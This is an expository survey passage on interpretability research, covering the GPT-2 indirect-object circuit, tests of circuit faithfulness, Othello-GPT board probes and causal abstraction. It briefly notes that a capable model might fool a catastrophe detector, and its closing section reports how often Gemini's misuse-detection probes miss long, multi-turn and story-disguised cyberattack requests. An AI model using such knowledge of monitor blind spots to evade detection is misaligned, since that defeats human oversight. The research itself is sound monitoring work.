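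In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), writes that ARC has no non-trivial example in which it fully understands how to find structure in a network and use it to improve an estimate. There may also be a limit in principle, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, nobody could feasibly find its structure by studying the finished network, so ARC plans to record structure as training creates it.

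Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, describes the plan as two bets in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, which he considers less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

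### What provably safe AI would need

Some researchers want guarantees for far more powerful systems. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, propose building AI that comes with proofs that it meets requirements set by people. One suggestion is to use automated interpretability to extract what a neural network has learned and turn it into ordinary code, which is easier to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe an approach with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification according to the model.

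A proof about the network itself would need components like Gross and colleagues' three paths, with a known limit on the error in each component's description and a way to combine those limits that preserves the guarantee. Even if code is extracted from the network, someone still has to show that it matches the network closely enough, unless the code replaces the network.

AI could do much of the labour. Gross and colleagues devised their proof strategies by hand, but Christiano says that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work. If a simple program can check an AI's proof, that proof is as trustworthy as any other. But there is no short proof for an AI to find if the errors in a network cancel for no reason that can be stated briefly.

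Critics of these proposals also object that a proof needs a precise statement of what to prove. "Output the largest number" is precise, but nobody has a comparable definition of "do no serious harm". Winer writes that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well, and considers this question the most neglected part of ARC's research. *Competing with sampling* suggests using other AI systems as a "catastrophe detector" and estimating how often it would raise an alarm. The detector's output would then replace the definition of harm, but a sufficiently capable model might learn to fool the detector.

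A proof of accuracy must also specify the inputs. Gross and colleagues calculate accuracy by assuming that every sequence of numbers is equally likely, and they warn that the guarantee may be poor for a very different distribution. For a chatbot, the relevant inputs are whatever people will type, which nobody can specify in advance.

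## The circuit that picks the right name in GPT-2, and later tests of circuits

Unlike the transformers trained only to add numbers or find the largest one, GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, learned to predict text of every kind, so any one behaviour uses only part of the model's abilities. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out to explain how it completes sentences like "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The circuit they found was the most studied in any language model by 2024, according to Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, so researchers know more about its weaknesses than about those of most other circuits.

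Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time. The right name led by 3.56 points on average, enough to make "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". Most later tests of the circuit use this lead as their measure.

### Twenty-six heads in seven groups

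A simple procedure gives the right answer: list the names in the sentence, drop any name that appears twice, and output the remaining name. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure. The table describes the heads' roles in the example sentence.

| Group | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went", the word after the first "John" | Record that the preceding word was "John" |
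| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and record the same position |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | final "to" | Copy this record and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | Attend to a name and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | Attend to a name and lower its score |
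| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | Raise the right name's score if the name movers are missing |

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence, and again on the same template with three unrelated names. Then they reran the original sentence with one head's activity replaced by its activity from the other run. The replacement affected only the head's direct routes to a chosen destination, and they held all the other heads fixed. If the lead dropped sharply, that head was sending the destination something important about the names. They found the name movers by using the output as the destination, then found the S-inhibition heads by using the name movers as the destination, and repeated the process to find earlier heads.

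In the example, the previous-token heads first mark "went" as the word that follows "John". When the model reaches the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first one, and the induction heads use the mark to find "went". Both groups add the position of the first "John" to the residual stream. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads put about half of their attention on the second "John" and copy that position from it. The name movers use the position to mostly avoid "John". They put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average and copy "Mary" to the output. The negative name movers partly counteract them, which Wang and colleagues speculate may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

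They also checked that the name movers copy names. When they fed each name directly through a name mover's copying weights, the same name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The connection between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers is the nearest thing in the circuit to a narrow interface. Wang and colleagues found that it carries two signals, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. They replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with output from altered sentences, in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong name, and found that

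lead ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t.

Here p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the reversed one. With both signals reversed, the formula predicts a lead of −3.30. The measured lead was −3.16, so "John" led by almost as much as "Mary" originally had. The formula's average error was 7% of the original lead. Two numbers therefore summarise most of what four heads contribute to this task. The researchers could not say exactly how the model encodes the position.

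### How well the circuit stands in for the model

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three unrelated names. They averaged separately for each template, which preserves information such as the fact that a name should come next but removes information about which name. They kept the original activity of each circuit head only at the words where it has a role, which left 1.1% of all combinations of head and word position.

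With these replacements, the lead was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. This is good evidence that the 26 heads are sufficient, but all the MLP blocks stayed in place. When the researchers removed every MLP block after the first, the lead fell to −1.1, so the heads depend on a large amount of computation that nobody has described.

High faithfulness doesn't establish that a circuit is complete, since the model may have a second route to the same answer. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared their leads. The two leads stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the sets that would make the leads differ most, the leads differed by up to 3.09 points, almost the entire original lead. One of these sets consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head.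 They couldn't explain why these sets mattered.

Their last test, minimality, checks whether each head is needed. A head passes if removing it changes the lead after some other heads have been removed. All 26 passed, but the changes ranged from about 1% of the original lead, for two of the backup heads, to 37%, for one duplicate-token head.

The 87% figure is not enough to justify choosing the full circuit, because a smaller circuit scored better on faithfulness. The smaller circuit had 13 of the same heads, with no backup or negative heads, and its lead was within 0.1 points of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. However, it did worse than the full circuit when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads.

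### Heads that take over from others

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads unexpectedly, when they removed all three name movers at once and the lead fell by only 5%. Other heads that had contributed little now raised the score of "Mary", and one of the negative name movers began to support the right answer. The researchers labelled the eight most influential of the new heads as backups, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers when no heads are removed, and one of the others normally favours the wrong name.

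They guessed that training with dropout had made the model robust to missing parts. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that other layers compensate for a removed attention layer even in language models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They also found that removing one layer typically affects only a few later layers, which is more encouraging for finding separable parts.

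Some of the compensation comes from rescaling, because a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size before computing its final scores. If removing a head makes that measure 10% smaller, everything else in the stream counts for about 11% more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) confirmed this effect in several models. In Pythia-160M, for example, rescaling alone repaired some of the damage from removing a head that had no later head or MLP block to compensate for it. The amount of self-repair was too noisy to summarise in a single figure.

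Self-repair makes it hard to test whether a component is necessary. The name movers do most of the copying when the model runs normally, yet removing them barely harms it because other heads take over. An engineer who relied on ablation alone would therefore conclude that the name movers don't matter. Self-repair also limits what a description of the intact model can predict, because an engineer couldn't tell from the name movers' ordinary behaviour which heads will replace them.

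### Sentences with two repeated names

The procedure of dropping repeated names works only if just one name is repeated. Wang and colleagues used this to look for a weakness in the model. Just before the part in which John gives something away, they added a sentence that repeats the right name, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John instead had no such effect, so the added length did not cause the errors. This is a success for the explanation, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without it.

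The procedure should leave no name here, but the model is still usually right. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on similar sentences. They also tested it on sentences with three mentions of Mary, where a rule that drops the most frequent name would choose "John".

| Sentences | Full model's lead | Original circuit's lead | Extended circuit's lead |
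|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The circuit outperforms the full model on sentences where the circuit's stated procedure should fail. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a path to the duplicate-token heads, and the test cuts all other paths. The heads therefore never receive the information that "Mary" is repeated too, so the test itself in effect identifies "John" as the name to avoid. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

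The researchers then repeated the original search on the new sentences and found the same 26 heads, with 10 more connections for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. These extended circuits recovered about 77% of the model's lead. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. I think the heads generalise but the description of the circuit doesn't. The extended circuit passes both names to the S-inhibition heads, and its choice depends partly on which name came first, a factor that the original procedure doesn't mention.

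### Scores that depend on the test

A researcher testing a circuit must choose what replaces the missing activity, and whether to replace a head's whole output or only particular connections. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two made all the same choices. They then retested the indirect-object circuit, which had originally scored 87%, and found that other reasonable choices gave scores above 100% or below zero. The test that best matched the original hypothesis, which cut only connections outside the circuit and distinguished between word positions, gave a median score well above 100%.

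The score also depends on the method of averaging. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average lead by the model's average lead. Calculating the percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives a much higher figure, because some of the percentages are very large. If the model's lead on a sentence is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that sentence scores 20,000%, and Miller and colleagues found a few outliers of this size. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, which is a more serious problem for a contract than the average falling short of 100%.

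Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. If researchers replace the activity of ablated components with zeros, the circuit must include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. If they use averages from similar sentences, the averages already supply that information, and the circuit only has to pick the right name. Both tasks are legitimate, but they have different circuits.

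Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such scores with statistical tests. They set three strict requirements:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's performance.
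- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant connection that the researchers added at random.

Two circuits in transformers compiled from short programs, rather than trained, passed all three tests. None of the four circuits from trained transformers passed all three. A circuit that continues repeated sequences passed the tests for independence and minimality, and one that completes documentation for Python functions passed only the test for minimality. The indirect-object circuit and a circuit for comparing years failed all three.

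These failures are less serious than they sound. A circuit that reached 99% of the model's score on every input would fail the equivalence test, because the model would score higher every time. Shi and colleagues also found that the circuits were far from random subnetworks. But the minimality failures do point to unnecessary parts, since two of the circuits could lose 20% of their connections with little effect.

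### Finding circuits automatically

Path patching by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have automated it. The best-known method is ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery). According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), ACDC treats the model as a graph of heads and MLP blocks and works back from the output to the input, removing the connections that the task doesn't need. It usually identifies these by patching each connection and measuring how much the model's predicted probabilities change. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that it recovers most of a circuit that researchers had found by hand.

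Miller and colleagues warn that such comparisons can mislead if the two searches used different ablations. They studied a small compiled transformer whose algorithm is known. One connection carries only the positions of words, which are the same for every input, so replacing its activity with activity from another input changes nothing, while replacing it with zeros breaks the model. ACDC had seemed to make mistakes on compiled models like this one because its ablations differed from those used to define the "correct" circuit. When the ablations matched, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

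ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each connection, which takes a lot of compute in large models. Newer methods use gradients to estimate all the effects at once. To score a component, they multiply the change in its activity between two inputs by an estimate of how sensitive the right answer's score is to that activity. This made it possible to compare thousands of circuits.

### Circuits that recur but are not specific

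Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether a circuit recurs across examples of the same task and whether it is specific to that task. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and one Qwen3. The six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

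For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every component and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these example circuits. They did this twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and once with individual MLP neurons. They also used two gradient-based scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

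They then set each task's circuit to zero and measured how much accuracy dropped on 200 new examples. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from zeroing its own circuit, minus the average drop from zeroing each of the other five tasks' circuits.

| Components | Method | Median share of an example's circuit that is in the task circuit | Loss beyond removing random components (share of original accuracy) | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
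|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent, but removing the circuit for addition harms performance on the science questions about as much as removing the circuit for those questions. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but only about 4% of the neurons that matter for a typical example belong to the task's circuit. Neither kind would give an engineer a part that is both consistent and specific to one task. These results also held when Li and Subramani replaced the removed components' activity with averages instead of zeros, which answers one of Miller and colleagues' main concerns.

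The MLP blocks explain much of the lack of specificity. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so each example's circuit contains about 24. With EAP-IG on addition, almost all of these were MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26. A circuit that includes nearly every MLP block will look the same from one task to the next, and removing it will ruin performance on almost any task. It also leaves too few other MLP blocks for a fair random comparison, so the 56% in the table is probably too high for this model. With RelP, the gap was about 13 points in the two Gemma models and close to zero in the other three.

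Li and Subramani also tested whether the components that two tasks don't share are specific to their own task. Removing these components generally harmed other tasks at least as much. The exception was addition, where the components found only in its circuit accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. This is the study's clearest sign of a specialised part, and it is plausible that arithmetic would have one.

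The two scoring methods often produced different circuits. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits), their circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, compared with about 0.05 for random circuits of this size. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task. That makes it risky to speak of "the" circuit for a task, and it raises the question of whether one network can support several equally good explanations.

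Removing the neuron circuit for the indirect-object task had no effect on accuracy. An experiment with learned features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples also left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top features for each example made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ between examples.

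These results weaken a common argument that circuits with many components in common share an algorithm. They don't directly refute Wang and colleagues, whose circuit specifies where in the sentence each head acts and leaves the MLP blocks alone. The argument appears in earlier work cited by Li and Subramani, in which the indirect-object circuit in a larger GPT-2 shared 78% of its heads with a circuit for identifying the colours of objects. Those researchers took the overlap as evidence of a shared algorithm, and *Circuit Compositions* made a similar case for string editing. If the circuits for addition and science questions also overlap heavily, some of the shared components may be ones that every task needs.

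Li and Subramani did not test multi-step tasks or models above 4 billion parameters. Larger models might have enough capacity to form circuits that are both stable and distinct, but nobody has shown that they do.

### Joining 39 circuits into a syllable transcriber

If circuits were modules, people could combine them to do something new. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) tried this in *CircuitTree* on a larger scale than earlier researchers, who had joined only a few circuits at a time. From HuBERT-base, a 12-layer transformer that processes speech, they extracted 39 circuits, one for each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants in English. Each circuit keeps a small share of the model's weights and connections and detects whether its sound is present in a recorded syllable.

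Combining all the circuits' weights did not work, even for pairs of vowels. Some circuits keep several times as many weights as others and dominate the result. A weight necessary for one circuit can also disrupt another. Wei and colleagues therefore rescaled the circuits to balance them, then went through the model one weight matrix at a time. They let circuits share a matrix only if every circuit's score on its own sound stayed within two percentage points of its original value. They merged circuits in pairs, then merged the pairs into fours, and so on. If a larger group could not share a matrix, the smaller groups within it kept any sharing that had already worked.

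To transcribe a syllable, another circuit decides whether the consonant or the vowel comes first, and the merged vowel and consonant circuits then identify the two sounds. The system got 64.8% of syllables right, compared with 66.0% when all the circuits ran separately. Almost all the matrices (99.5%) were shared by at least some sounds, and 30.3% were shared by all of them. The first figure exaggerates the overlap between the circuits, since it includes matrices that only a few sounds share.

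This is the best evidence so far that separately extracted circuits can still work when combined. No single circuit of the 39 could transcribe a syllable, and the merging procedure never optimised for that task. These circuits do better on the fifth test for a module, whether a part still works in new combinations, than Pan and Rajan's image modules did when paired across datasets.

The combination is simple, though. The sound detectors work side by side, and the system picks the vowel and the consonant detected with the highest confidence. No detector uses another's output, so the experiment doesn't test whether errors grow along a chain. Wei and colleagues also had to retest the circuits at every step. Merging 16 circuits in pairs, with the 193 matrices in their setup, takes 193 × 16 × 4, or 12,352, evaluations. With contracts, an engineer could check each circuit once and know in advance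 which combinations would work.

The experiment does not show whether HuBERT itself uses these circuits to recognise sounds. Wei and colleagues extracted them by training a mask to do well at each detection task, and this kind of pruning can produce a circuit that performs the task differently from the full model.

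## Variables read from activations: board positions, price brackets and deployed probes

Researchers can search a network for a circuit, which is a set of components, or for a variable, such as the colour of a disc on a board. They can look for a variable without first deciding which components hold it, usually by training a map from the network's activity to the variable's value. Like the masks that Wei and colleagues trained on HuBERT, which could perform a task differently from the full model, a trained map may not reflect how the network works. It may find a variable that the network never uses, or compute the variable itself.

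### A board inside a model of Othello moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 tiles. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The training games consisted of random legal moves, written as sequences of tile names such as "E3", with no rules or pictures of the board. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before.

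Memorisation can't explain this. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy of the model without any games that start with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy's error rate was still only 0.02% on games that weren't in its training data.

A program that tracked the board could predict legal moves, so the researchers used probes to look for the board in the model's activations. A probe for one tile takes the 512 numbers in the residual stream after a chosen layer and gives probabilities for "black", "white" and "empty". To train it, they ran games through the frozen model, recorded its activations, and labelled each record with the tile's true state. They adjusted the probe's weights to reduce its errors on 80% of the records and tested it on the rest. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each answer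 and picks the answer with the largest sum. A non-linear probe first passes the numbers through a layer of ReLU neurons.

The linear probes got at least 20.4% of tiles wrong, while the best non-linear probes got 1.7% wrong. On an untrained copy of the model, non-linear probes got about 25% wrong, so most of their success depends on what the model learned. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly.

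Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works if it classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. This change raised accuracy to 99.6%.

The choice matters because a linear probe can't recover a disc's colour from the "mine" or "yours" label and the player to move, but a non-linear probe can. Let r be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let s be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when the product rs is 1 and white when it is −1, and no weighted sum of r and s can separate these cases. The linear probe's accuracy on colours fits this account. About 53% of tiles are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of each disc would get about 76%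 right, close to the 79.6% that Li and colleagues measured.

The 99.6% accuracy is an average over single tiles. If errors on different tiles were independent, the probe would get all 64 tiles right in about 77% of positions.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

High accuracy can mislead because the probe may learn to calculate the variable itself from whatever the activity preserves of the input. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. They gave each word a random label and trained a second probe of the same design to predict the labels. Because the labels were random, success at predicting them must come from the probe's own capacity to memorise. If probes of this design get 97% of parts of speech right and 90% of random labels right, the first result is weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025),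 in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, list several other ways to limit or penalise a probe's complexity and note that researchers never settled on one.

The other problem is that the network may carry information it doesn't use, as Saha and colleagues found for single directions that predicted the strength of motion and colour evidence. A control task can't detect this. Researchers have to change the variable inside the network and see whether the output changes to match.

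Li and colleagues chose a position and a tile, then adjusted the model's activations until the probe gave a different colour for that tile. They compared the model's top N predictions with the N moves that were legal on the edited board, counting an error for each illegal move included and each legal move left out. Across 1,000 cases, the model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, with an average of 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

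Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left an average of 0.02. This is much stronger evidence than an ablation that only damages performance, because the researchers predicted which moves would appear and disappear.

The board is still not a cleanly separated module. Both groups had to edit several layers to get these results. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, they changed a disc at the fifth layer and the next layer changed it back. The model also doesn't always compute the board before the moves. Nanda and colleagues found positions, from about the middle of the game onwards, in which the correct moves were readable at an earlier layer than the correct board. These positions became more common towards the end. Edits to the board still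 changed the predictions in late positions, so they suggest that the model has more than one circuit for finding legal moves.

The basic finding seems robust. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can recover the board even from a one-layer Othello-GPT. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to seven families of language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that they learn the board's layout.

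### Two variables in a model that checks prices

In Othello, researchers knew the board was the natural variable to look for. For most tasks, they have to propose an algorithm and test whether the network follows it. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a correct higher-level description of a network. It requires that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activity in the network.

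Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price bracket and an amount, and asked the model to answer "yes" if the amount was inside the bracket and "no" otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. One natural algorithm has two true-or-false variables:

- L is true if the amount is above the lower limit.
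- U is true if the amount is below the upper limit.

The answer is "yes" if both are true.

An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one input, called the base, but sets a variable to the value it has on another input, called the source. Suppose the source has a bracket of $3 to $8 and an amount of $5, so L and U are both true. The table shows the effect of copying L from this source into two bases.

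| Base | L | U | Answer | Answer after copying L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 to $6, amount $1 | false | true | no | yes |
| $2 to $6, amount $7 | true | false | no | no |

If some part of Alpaca's activity represents L, copying that part from the source should change the answer in the first case but not in the second. Copying all the activity that determines the answer would wrongly change both answers to "yes".

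A single variable may be spread over many neurons, so Wu and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns where to make the copy. It rotates the activity h with a matrix R, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with those from the source, and rotates back:

new h = R⁻¹[(1 − m) × R h(base) + m × R h(source)].

The mask m is 1 for the coordinates to replace and 0 for the others, and it multiplies each coordinate separately. Training keeps Alpaca's weights fixed and adjusts R to make the model's answers after these swaps match the algorithm's. Wu and colleagues also let training choose how many coordinates to replace. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the coordinates.

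The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms at seven layers and many word positions. The table shows the best score for each algorithm, next to a typical score when R is a random rotation.

| Variables in the algorithm | Best score | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| L only | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
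| L and U | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the bracket | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The bracket as a single unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two algorithms clearly fit better. Their variables were easy to find around layer 10, shortly after the amount, and later at the final token, where the model gives its answer.

The learned rotation also transferred to new prompts. Wu and colleagues trained one for L on the bracket $5.49 to $8.49, then used it unchanged on $2.51 to $5.51, where it scored 0.95, compared with 0.94 on the original bracket. Rotations for both variables scored 0.83 when the prompt began with irrelevant text, and again when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". This is good evidence that the rotation captures something general about how Alpaca compares prices. But even at the best location, about one swap in seven with L and U gave the wrong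 answer, so the result falls well short of a guarantee.

Wu and colleagues say that a perfect score would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. A poor score doesn't rule out an algorithm, because the network might represent the algorithm's variables in a highly non-linear way.

### Several explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

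They used two strategies. In the first, they listed every circuit that computes XOR correctly on its own, then looked for logic gates that match the activity of each circuit's neurons. They found many perfect circuits, and more than one valid interpretation for a given circuit. In the second, they started from an algorithm and searched for groups of neurons that match its variables. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, and both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy in the same network, each in several places.

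A simpler network shows how this can happen. Let the inputs a and b be 0 or 1, let the hidden neurons be

n₁ = ReLU(a − b) and n₂ = ReLU(b − a),

and let the output be true when the hidden neurons' sum is above 0.5. If activity of 1 means "true", n₁ computes "a and not b", n₂ computes "b and not a", and the output is true if either is. If activity of 0 means "true", n₁ computes "b or not a", n₂ computes "a or not b", and the output is true unless both are. Both descriptions are right on all four inputs. Now add a third neuron that duplicates n₁. The network then has two minimal circuits, because n₂ works equally well with either copy.

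Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not care. Contracts don't require uniqueness either, since two different divisions of a network can both have true guarantees. Non-uniqueness matters more when nobody can check every input, because two explanations that match on all the tested inputs may differ on the next one, and the usual scores give no reason to prefer either.

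### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, which are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that without a restriction on the map, the definition becomes almost empty. Any algorithm for a task matches any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one, as with strings of text.
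2. Different inputs always produce different activity, at every layer.
3. At every layer, there is some activity that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values produced by actual inputs, which is also what researchers test in practice.

The construction depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because every input produces distinct activity, a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table. It converts each activity vector into the value the algorithm's variable has for that input and stores that value in its own coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map has to turn the new coordinates back into activity that leads to the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such activity exists. Sutter and colleagues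 acknowledge that these two assumptions can fail in some networks, and they describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

Their experiments show that the problem also occurs in practice. They tested Pythia language models on the indirect-object task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2. Their algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a non-linear map, the score reached 100% even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. These models don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, so maps can fit an algorithm even in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

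In a separate experiment on a small network that compares vectors, one of the three algorithms stayed near 50% even with a non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was not powerful enough.

One response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear scores rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most powerful map scored almost perfectly throughout. They find this suggestive but can't justify the restriction formally, and the linear scores sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy. Othello-GPT shows another difficulty, since a researcher who allowed only linear maps and looked for black and white discs would have failed to find the board position.

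Another response is to test whether the map works on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map's score dropped sharply. Wu and colleagues had run a similar check on a random network with the same design as Alpaca. Even a linear map scored up to 69% there, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but it scored 0% on every transfer test. The results on Alpaca itself survived those tests, so the theorem doesn't undermine them. But a high score on ordinary held-out examples is not enough, because Sutter and colleagues' random models passed that test.

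Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the dispute to an older one in philosophy. If a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping links their states, then almost anything implements almost any computation. They defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means to implement an algorithm, but agree that the account must specify which mappings to allow. They argue that generalisation and prediction are the most useful guides to that choice.

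### Probes that watch for misuse

A probe can be useful as a monitor even if the network never uses the variable the probe reads. It only has to separate harmful from harmless activity reliably. It also needs very little extra compute, because the network has already computed the activations.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts failed on other kinds of input, especially very long ones.

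The simplest probe scores each token with a weighted sum and averages the scores. If a harmful request of 100 tokens sits in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it contributes only one part in 9,000 to the average. Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt has many more chances to contain one token with a high score. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages scores over ten neighbouring tokens at a time, giving more weight to tokens that seem relevant, and takes the highest average.

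The table shows how often several classifiers made mistakes. An attention probe averages over the whole prompt, giving some tokens more weight than others. The disguised attacks are harmful requests that another model rewrote as part of a story.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
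| Linear probe, simple average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Probe using the highest scores | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Better probe design therefore almost solved the problem with long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Neither approach helped much in detecting disguised attacks. The probes also missed many attacks spread over several turns, although their training data included such attacks.

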